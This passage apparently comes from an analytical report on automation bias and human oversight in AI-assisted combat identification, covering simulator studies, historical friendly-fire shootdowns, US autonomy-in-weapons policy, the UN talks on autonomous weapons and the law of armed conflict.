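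The label "60 per cent reliable" also describes the aid poorly. In each scenario it answered "unknown" for ten enemies and two friends, so five out of six unknown targets were enemies. Firing at one in near-darkness was therefore defensible under the soldiers' orders. Where few contacts were hostile, as in the earlier mix, a soldier who still fired at unknown targets out of habit from the range would mostly be shooting at friends and civilians.

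The experiment could not show what happens when an aid calls an enemy "friend", because neither aid ever did so.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Kogler built on a 2001 laboratory study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which students searched photographs of terrain for camouflaged soldiers with the help of an automated detector. The detector was right 60, 75 or 100 per cent of the time. The students over-relied on it more than they under-relied on it, even when it was very unreliable, and did not seem especially sensitive to its reliability.

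A Canadian programme then studied whether better information would help. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 participants a simulated identification task with and without an aid that could return "unknown". They varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was.

The measure of reliance was *response bias*, which is how readily a person shoots given the same visual evidence. A user who relies on the system appropriately should need less visual evidence before firing if "unknown" nearly always means an enemy, and more if it often means a friend. Participants who knew the system's reliability made this adjustment more appropriately than those who had to work out the reliability themselves.

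Participants who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but the researchers found no direct correlation between belief and reliance. Briefing a crew on the classifier's accuracy may therefore inform them without changing how much they rely on it.

A reliability figure given in a briefing also goes out of date when conditions change. In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested displays that showed the aid's reliability with each identification. The displays showed reliability as either a pie chart or a random mesh, and either combined it with identity in one symbol or showed the two separately.

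Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined symbol. Those with the mesh also told friends from enemies better than those with the pie chart, though in a second experiment with still scenes this advantage appeared only at lower reliability levels. *Combat Identification (15au)*, the Canadian programme's final report, describes an earlier experiment with similar results (Bryant, 2009).

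For a fighter crew, these results favour showing the classifier's reliability in the track symbol, where a pilot sees it while reading the identity. However, the display can only show a reliability that somebody has measured. For Shaya's image network, a symbol based on its accuracy with familiar vehicle types would have greatly overstated its reliability on unfamiliar ones.

None of these experiments took place in the field. Bryant reports that the programme had planned a field evaluation of its models of how soldiers identify targets, but cancelled it because no exercise allowed enough experimental control. The most promising was a 2008 exercise at a Florida air base, but the forward air controllers, who were central to identification, took part as exercise staff, so their decisions produced no data.

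### What people bring to the task

People's background knowledge of AI also affects how much they rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an aircraft identification task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either a person or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most knowledge. Task difficulty and the description of the adviser's competence also made a difference.

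Horowitz and Kahn's sample was far larger than those in the military experiments, but it consisted of members of the public, and nobody's life was at stake. Their results are therefore little help in estimating how often a trained operator accepts a wrong identification. The pattern they found is still a reason for caution about short training courses, since an hour's introduction to a classifier might make a sceptical operator overconfident. Their study can't show whether training would have that effect, because it compared people with different levels of knowledge.

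### Pilots, decoys and misleading scores

More recently, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) tested an aid in a realistic cockpit. Twenty-eight people flew an F-16 simulator while directing four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet. Their task was to find and attack enemy air defences. Half were military pilots, and half had little or no flying experience. Scielzo and Lin work for CAE USA, the simulation company that paid for the study.

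Each of the four missions had five tracks, which could be real targets or decoys. The software combined the uncrewed aircraft's sensor readings into a confidence score for each track, and the rules told participants to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. The experimenter controlled whether the scores were accurate or misleading. Participants could also open each aircraft's sensor data to check the combined score, an option much like the sensor-by-sensor display that Couch and Miller propose.

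Participants rated their trust from one to five throughout each mission. The average was 3.82 in missions with mostly accurate scores and 2.37 in missions with mostly misleading ones. They also followed fewer recommendations in the misleading missions, which shows that they noticed the problem, but they still identified fewer tracks correctly.

Scielzo and Lin report compliance by mission rather than by recommendation, so their results do not separate the two kinds of error. A participant who grew suspicious after three misleading scores might reject the next two even if they were accurate. This disuse would lower compliance in the same way as catching a bad recommendation. Scielzo and Lin also do not report how often participants opened the individual sensor data, so the experiment does not show whether such a display helps people catch errors.

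They suggest that first impressions set the level of trust for the rest of a mission, since accuracy that changed partway through made little difference. This is plausible, but their account of the missions is inconsistent. In the text, the third mission starts with three accurate scores and the fourth is misleading throughout, but in the table of conditions, the third is misleading throughout and the fourth starts with two accurate scores. The broad difference between accurate and misleading missions probably still holds, because trust in the third mission was high. The claim about first impressions is weaker, because it depends on exactly when the scores changed.

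Trust measured during missions did not correlate significantly with compliance or accuracy. Trust reported in a questionnaire after each mission did, with correlations of 0.48 for compliance and 0.41 for accuracy. By then participants had seen how their decisions turned out, so their ratings may have reflected those outcomes as much as the software itself.

After each attack or dismissal, the simulator showed participants whether they had been right, which let them discover within minutes that the scores were misleading. In combat, a fighter crew that fires at a distant aircraft may not learn for hours what it was, and a crew that holds fire may never learn. Without such feedback, crews would probably take longer to lose trust in a misleading aid.

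### Reading the shootdown record

Accident investigators mostly see the identification errors that operators missed. When an operator overrides a false "hostile" label, the aircraft lands safely and there may be no report. Investigations can therefore show how a check failed, but not how often such checks succeed. In an experiment, researchers can also count the errors that operators catch.

Some people conclude from the record that automation misled the operators, and that the remedy is better software or more scepticism. Others conclude that the operators misread accurate data, and that a more sceptical crew might do even worse. The cases do not all support the same conclusion.

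#### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with the ship's recorded data. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the recordings showed it climbing. They had also reported a military transponder code that they associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The recordings contained only a civilian code from the airliner.

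Fogarty's team thought the false code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport. An operator had to place the query over a chosen area, and may have left it over the airport as the airliner flew on. If so, the friendly-status check produced a genuine reply from the wrong aircraft, and the failure was in correlation, the matching of replies to aircraft. The crew relied on a person to do that matching, and then on spoken reports that spread the mistake around the control room.

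The investigators found that the Aegis system had worked as designed, and thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. The crew had heard warnings about Iranian F-14s at Bandar Abbas and was already in a gunfight. Bryant describes a small Canadian experiment with a similar finding, in which 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage. Telling them to expect a threat marginally increased how often they mistook a friend or neutral for an enemy.

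The evidence in this case favours the second reading, that operators misread sound data. The system was still partly at fault, because correct data can be hard to read on a screen. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improvements to the displays when he reviewed the investigation. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from small numerical displays in the middle of a battle. An agent that showed "climbing" beside the track would have let the captain check the spoken reports.

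#### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had apparently targeted his aircraft. The strike damaged the radar but hurt no one.

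In the Tornado case, Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this class were too broad, so an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The battery sent an identification query and received no valid reply, possibly because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The battery also lacked the communications to get a wider picture of the sky. The crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide.

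The crew relied on software to check whether a target was an enemy, and that check failed first. The check for whether it was friendly then failed too, and nobody outside the battery could correct either result in time. In the F/A-18 case, the system reported a ballistic missile when only an aircraft was present.

In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force described the Patriot system's operating procedure as largely automatic and said that crews had learned to trust the software. It also criticised the performance of the identification equipment and the poor exchange of information between air defence units.

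The task force pointed out that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in a theatre with about 60 Patriot units, creating potentially millions of encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. If a battery made a dangerous mistake in only one encounter in a million, 2.5 million encounters would produce two or three such mistakes. Iraq fired very few ballistic missiles by comparison, so an alarm was much more likely to come from a false missile track than crews had been trained to expect.

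*Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) attributes the shootdowns to excess trust, which turned a system with a human in the loop into "a de facto fully autonomous weapon". The official findings broadly support this, and the first reading fits the Patriot cases better than the other readings do. But "excess trust" suggests that the crew ignored a warning. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no identification reply from the aircraft, no wider picture of the airspace and one minute to decide, so they had little evidence to set against the label. They relied on a wrong classification, but this was only partly automation bias in the strict sense. In the terms of the earlier calculation, their catch rate was close to zero because they had no independent way to check the label.

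Making crews more sceptical therefore isn't enough. An operator who distrusted every missile warning would have protected the Tornado but might have let a real missile hit the battery. A working link to headquarters would have helped protect both the aircraft and the battery. Hayhurst and colleagues complain that the Army still judges a Patriot unit's readiness by its maintenance and equipment, without assessing the data and software that produce the classifications.

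#### The *Gettysburg* shootdown

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the *Harry S. Truman*, the aircraft carrier it was in the Red Sea to protect. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the returning jets for more of these weapons.

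In an investigation published in December 2025, the Navy concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available. It blamed a lack of training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group, weak cohesion within the group, and people on the cruiser not challenging the captain's understanding of the situation forcefully enough. It also described problems with the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and sharing their positions.

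The friendly-status check was therefore the weak point, and both machines and people contributed to its failure. Faulty equipment removed some of the evidence that the jets were friendly. The remaining evidence included the carrier's flight operations, which other people in the group knew about. A supporter in the control room could have asked whether the carrier was recovering aircraft.

This supports the second reading more than the first, though the data was incomplete as well as misread. The findings describe a team that should have provided several independent checks and didn't, rather than a crew that accepted a confident machine identification against its own judgement. Every officer in that room could in principle have "improved reliability", but that also requires someone to speak up and the captain to have time to listen.

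#### Ukraine International Airlines 752

A fourth case fits neither reading well. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

According to the final report of Iran's civil aviation authority, the unit had moved its mobile launcher and failed to realign it with north. Its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required approval.

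If this account is right, the radar measured the aircraft's direction correctly relative to the launcher, but the software displayed it against an incorrect north. The operator read the display correctly. The people who set up the equipment made the mistake, and it affected every bearing on the screen. Looking at the screen more carefully would not have exposed it, but a call to the airport or another radar unit might have.

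This account comes from Iran's investigation of its own armed forces, and Canada, which lost dozens of citizens and residents, criticised it as incomplete. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for the failures that led to it, including the decision to keep the airspace open to airliners.

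## What oversight requires of the human role

In most of these shootdowns, someone could have withheld fire but lacked either the evidence to doubt the identification or the chance to act on a doubt. Approval works as a check only if the approver can reach a different conclusion and act on it. That requires time, access to the evidence, the competence to judge it, and the power to refuse or delay.

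### What an approver needs

Couch and Miller list seven threats to a person's autonomy in a team with AI agents. They give only the list, so the examples and safeguards below are illustrative.

| Threat | How it could spoil an approval | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | The contact reaches missile range before the officer has read the evidence | A limit on how many contacts one officer reviews |
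| Lack of expertise | The officer cannot tell that a radar signature came from a bad angle | Training on that sensor's typical errors |
| Lack of situation awareness | The officer does not know that a friendly formation is returning | Flight plans and position reports on the same display |
| Lack of mental capacity | The officer is also directing a gunfight | A second officer, or fewer duties |
| Badly calibrated trust | The officer accepts everything, or rejects everything | Measured reliability beside each identification |
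| Inability to command | The console offers no way to keep a track at "unknown" | A control that refuses or delays the label |
| Bias | A warning about enemy fighters colours every reading | A report from someone who has not heard the warning |

An officer's power to refuse depends on more than having a button for it. Having to justify every refusal, but no approvals, weakens that power.

Operators may also be unable to use evidence that is on their screen. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical air traffic control tool that recommends the order in which aircraft land. Its recommendation may change too often, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. A controller who keeps getting such recommendations may start to ignore them or follow them without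 understanding them. A fighter crew would face the same problem if an identity label kept switching between "unknown" and "hostile".

Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the decisions they accept. Suppose an agent is wrong in 5 per cent of its recommendations, and an officer approves 200 in a row. An officer who caught even half of the errors would have less than a 1 per cent chance of approving all 200. So either the software is much better than its test results or the officer has stopped checking. Planting known errors in an exercise could show which explanation is right.

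### Twelve contacts in sixty seconds

If twelve contacts need a decision within a minute, one officer has five seconds for each. Finding the next track on the display might take one of those seconds. If passing on an order to fire takes fifteen seconds, only 45 remain for all twelve, or less than four each.

The pilot in the earlier example needed 15 seconds to decide on an identity after software had compared the reports. At that rate, an officer could review four contacts in the full minute, and the other eight would go unreviewed. Three officers could cover all twelve if they could divide the contacts and still stay aware of what the others knew.

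Software could also shorten the queue. If eight of the twelve tracks return valid encrypted replies, the officer can spend the whole minute on the other four. This shifts the risk to those eight, since an old reply attached to the wrong track would hide an enemy from the only person checking.

The designer also has to decide what happens to a contact that no operator reviews in time. If the system fires by default, calling it "human-supervised" would be misleading.

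### Why a person in the loop cannot keep up with the agent

Couch and Miller argue that AI cannot speed up a single decision while a person is in the loop. Their argument depends on a strict definition of "in the loop", under which the person works through the whole decision alongside the agent. The decision is complete only when the slower of the two finishes, so an agent that works faster than the person doesn't speed it up.

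Having the pilot check the agent's answer independently may delay the decision. The pilot in the earlier example needed 55 seconds to compare the reports and decide alone. If the pilot does all of that and then spends five seconds weighing the agent's answer, the decision takes 60 seconds. The 17-second version was faster only because the agent compared the reports and the pilot merely supervised it.

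The claim is nearly true by definition, but it is slightly too strong, because software can speed up a person's work without taking it over. A display that puts altitude, reply and track history side by side might cut the time the pilot needs to compare them from 40 seconds to 20. The limit applies only to time saved by replacing human work, which accounts for most of the promised speed.

Couch and Miller propose the split described earlier, in which the pilot supervises the lower-level decisions and makes the final identification. The pilot then uses the 15 seconds for that identification, the decision that could kill someone.

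*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, concedes that human involvement may add delay but argues that the extra time can allow more accurate discernment. The benefit depends on how the time is used. A pilot's answer to a radio call could settle the identity within twenty seconds, but an operator who spent those seconds rereading the same label would learn nothing new.

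### When the software has already filtered the evidence

Dividing decisions into lower and higher ones has a weakness, because the lower ones determine what the person sees. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) argues more generally that discussion of the human in the loop tends to focus on the end of the process, which diverts attention from earlier stages such as preparing and processing data.

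In the case of the silent aircraft, suppose the correlation software uses a strict threshold and leaves the report of the returning friendly aircraft unattached. The pilot sees an aircraft that does not reply and a report of an enemy type. Under the earlier method, the probability of an enemy rises from 0.52 to 0.73, and the probability of a friend falls from 0.38 to 0.13. A careful pilot with plenty of time could reasonably approve "hostile", because nothing on the screen contradicts it.

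The objection is right about omissions, because a final reviewer can correct a misreading they can see but can't weigh a report they never received. A link from the track to nearby unattached reports would help, though the reviewer would have more to read.

The same problem affects contacts that the software doesn't flag. Of every 10,000 contacts, the earlier classifier left 9,050 unflagged, and 25 of those were hostile. A reviewer would have to examine about 360 unflagged contacts to find one hostile, which is not feasible during a fight but is practical afterwards with recorded data. The engineer who sets the flagging threshold may therefore influence more identifications than any pilot, and oversight that covers only the pilot leaves out the choice of threshold.

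### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

Several provisions affect whether human approval is useful. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status clearly, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

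The Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided the weapons select equipment rather than people as targets. The automatic modes of air defence systems resemble the weapons in this second group.

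Whether the directive applies to software that only recommends an identity depends on where the software is installed. The directive's glossary counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if software finds, tracks and identifies them. A classifier built into a missile battery is therefore part of a weapon system, and the design and testing rules apply to it. The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", so it probably doesn't cover the same classifier on a separate intelligence display, although the classifier's label could lead to the same missile launch.

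*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to close this gap by treating the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring recommendation software under the rules. It would also give reviewers more systems to review and require them to decide where the chain begins. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse categories such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

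### US policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a 30 November deadline for a new command that will bring the military's drone programmes together, but the milestones she lists do not include the directive.

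A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risk that a hurried revision would weaken safeguards. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons, or "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He thus counts recommendations, as well as weapons, as a possible cause of friendly fire. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the present rules. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging how those rules work.

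Broader AI policy does cover recommendation software, but with less force. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

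Ten projects out of more than 300 can't show how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The staffing shortfall is clearer, since the division that helps teach the guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. The director of the review told the US radio network NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that the tenets are a memo rather than a department instruction.

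There is political pressure to field AI quickly. A January 2026 memo called for an "AI-first" force, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Slow identification is dangerous for an air defence crew facing a mass attack. But a faster classifier would not shorten the time a person needs to check its output, so quicker fielding makes the conditions for that review more important.

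### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

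Most countries wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" as a compromise, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

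There is no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) gives the usual description of them as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. Software that recommends an identity to an officer does not fit this description, because the officer still selects the target.

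| Arrangement | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Usual description in the UN talks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity recommendations on a separate display | Probably outside | Outside |
| Identity software in a battery whose operator selects every target | Inside, without senior review | Outside |
| Automatic local defence that an operator supervises | Inside, often without senior review | Probably inside |
| A drone that selects and attacks targets alone | Inside, usually with senior review | Inside |

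The boundary is less secure than the table suggests. An officer who approves every label within two seconds selects the target only formally. A future legal instrument could cover some recommendation systems if it defined human intervention by its quality, but if pressing a button were enough, a state could stay outside it with very little supervision.

### Distinction, precaution and doubt

The law of armed conflict applies whatever software a force uses, because its duties fall on the people and states that carry out attacks. *Distinction* allows attacks on combatants and military objectives, and forbids targeting civilians or civilian objects. *Precaution* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

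Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on these duties, a force must consider a person a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status. Article 52 has a similar presumption about the use of objects normally devoted to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. When it ratified the treaty, the United Kingdom declared that it understood the rule on persons to apply only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and not to override a commander's duty to protect their own troops.

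The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* of 2015 denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision moved closer to the treaty by directing decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The two texts now differ mainly in emphasis, since the treaty focuses on doubt and the manual on the information that could overcome it. Neither expresses the required level of certainty as a percentage.

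The treaty applies less clearly when one aircraft attacks another, because its detailed protections mostly concern civilians and civilian objects on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, in addition to the other rules that govern such combat. An airliner remains a civilian object whichever rules apply.

An "unknown" label is not enough to show that a contact is a military objective. Someone has to take any feasible further step, such as checking civil flight plans, calling the aircraft on an emergency frequency, or sending a fighter to look. Software may make this duty more demanding. If an agent can compare a track with civil flight plans in a second, a commander will find it hard to argue that the check was not feasible.

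The legal presumption also covers only part of the doubt about an "unknown". It protects civilians, but a friendly fighter with a broken transponder depends on the rules of engagement and its own side's care. A radar signature that ruled out every airliner would remove most of the legal doubt about the silent aircraft but would not reduce the risk of friendly fire. A display could therefore distinguish "unknown, may be civilian" from "unknown, military aircraft of either side". Software that uses belief masses can already represent this distinction by assigning belief to "friend or enemy" without assigning any to "neutral".

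A weapons-free order does not suspend these duties. Most of the silent contacts in the earlier traffic were airliners, so firing at unknowns on silence alone would be indefensible. If the authorities had first closed the airspace and every airliner had left, the silent contacts would have been 3 friendly and 4.5 hostile aircraft, or 60 per cent hostile. An order to clear the airspace can protect more civilians than any improvement to the classifier.

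When there is no time for another check, the officer has to decide on the information available. An attacking aircraft's behaviour is part of that information. If the evidence still doesn't indicate a military objective, the system should keep the label "unknown" rather than change it to "hostile" when a timer runs out.

### How much human judgement is enough

The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is usefully flexible. A battery facing a ballistic missile has seconds, while a patrol watching a slow aircraft may have minutes, so a single rule about human approval would suit one of them badly. But the standard doesn't include a test for what is "appropriate". One commander could give an officer two seconds to make a decision, another could give two minutes for the same decision, and both could claim to comply.

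Many participants in the international debate prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which sets a higher standard because the person's involvement has to make a difference. This standard also needs conditions that someone can check. Bode observes that the idea originally concerned mainly the last stage, when a weapon uses force, and that later versions cover a system's whole life, from research to retirement. The wider version fits identification better, since thresholds and libraries shape the result long before a contact appears.

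Bode also argues that a human in the loop may reassure outsiders without affecting decisions. The Patriot cases support this, because those crews had almost nothing to check the software's classification against. But the soldiers in Kogler's experiment overruled most of their aid's errors when they could see well. Testers can measure whether approval is nominal by recording how often reviewers reject wrong labels and how often they reject correct ones.

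Bode also objects that lists of what people and machines each do best assume fixed strengths, while working together creates new weaknesses, such as poor vigilance in someone who only monitors. The same objection applies to the assistance scale. An operator rated as able to "improve reliability" after an hour of active work might not deserve that rating after six hours of watching. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* links supervisory autonomy to passive monitoring and proposes structured intervention points and enforced reviews. These could keep a supervisor engaged, but each would take up some of the five seconds.

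The case for better automation deserves equal weight, because people caused or worsened several of the shootdowns. Couch and Miller note that agents may reduce errors from human bias or limited processing capacity, and Kogler's perfect aid eliminated friendly fire. An accurate machine with an occasional human veto could be safer than a tired officer reading raw data.

There is less evidence that today's aids improve decisions. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had participants choose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. In fairly simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that some of the alarm about such software is premature and that some of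 the optimism may be unfounded. A pilot tracking an aircraft beyond visual range cannot see it directly, so labels could do far more good or harm there.

### Who answers for the ratings

Someone has to be responsible for the claim about performance that each assistance rating makes. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has no such ratings, but it assigns much of the work that would support them. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing test standards and minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The operational test office evaluates whether the weapons it oversees meet testing standards in realistic conditions. The military services test their own systems and, with these two offices, arrange monitoring to detect when a change in the design or the environment requires new tests.

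These duties apply to weapon systems. For a recommendation tool outside the directive, it would be sensible for the developer to propose each rating, testers from outside the project to confirm it, and the commander who relies on the tool to accept it for a particular operation. A commander could lower a rating as soon as a crew reported trouble, but raising it would require new tests.

A high rating can require a large test. If 5 in 100 contacts are hostile, the earlier classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 2,000 of the non-hostile ones for 99 per cent of its flags to be correct. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, testers would need to run it on about 6,000 non-hostile contacts without a single false flag. Those contacts would also need to be varied, since 6,000 recordings of the same ten airliners would give little evidence of how the classifier handles other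 aircraft.

The supporter's rating also needs evidence. If officers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their observed catch rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 per cent. This estimate applies to officers with the same training, display and workload, so it may not hold for a new crew or a busier shift.

A software update can invalidate the software's rating. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon when changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. The same kinds of changes could trigger a review of recommendation software, without requiring the same committee. Engineers could run recorded signals through the old and new versions and examine every contact whose label changed, because an update that raises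 average accuracy might still make the software more likely to mistake one kind of airliner for a bomber.

Other Pentagon rules supply part of the necessary record. Since 8 September 2026, they have required people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical software, and development teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records would help an investigator trace a bad update, but a crew would not learn from them that the classifier's rating for rear views had fallen from yellow to orange.

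Moving a classifier to a new theatre can matter as much as changing its code. The image networks described earlier lost most of their accuracy in unfamiliar scenes. Even if a classifier kept its accuracy, reviewers would see more false flags for each real enemy in airspace where a smaller share of contacts is hostile.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the leaders of the new drone programme want each theatre to build its own mix of systems, and want expansion to depend on competitions, exercises and combat performance. Exercises can supply good evidence for ratings because the organisers know what every contact was. Combat is more realistic but a poorer measure of identification, because crews often never learn the identity of an aircraft they let pass.

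According to Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 keeps commanders at every level personally accountable for their obligations under the memorandum. Couch and Miller think current legal and ethical frameworks do not clearly define accountability when an AI system's decision breaks legal or social norms. A dated record of each rating, with the software version, the test conditions and the name of the person who accepted it, would let investigators distinguish an officer who ignored a known weakness from one who was never told about it. The record would not settle who is legally responsible.
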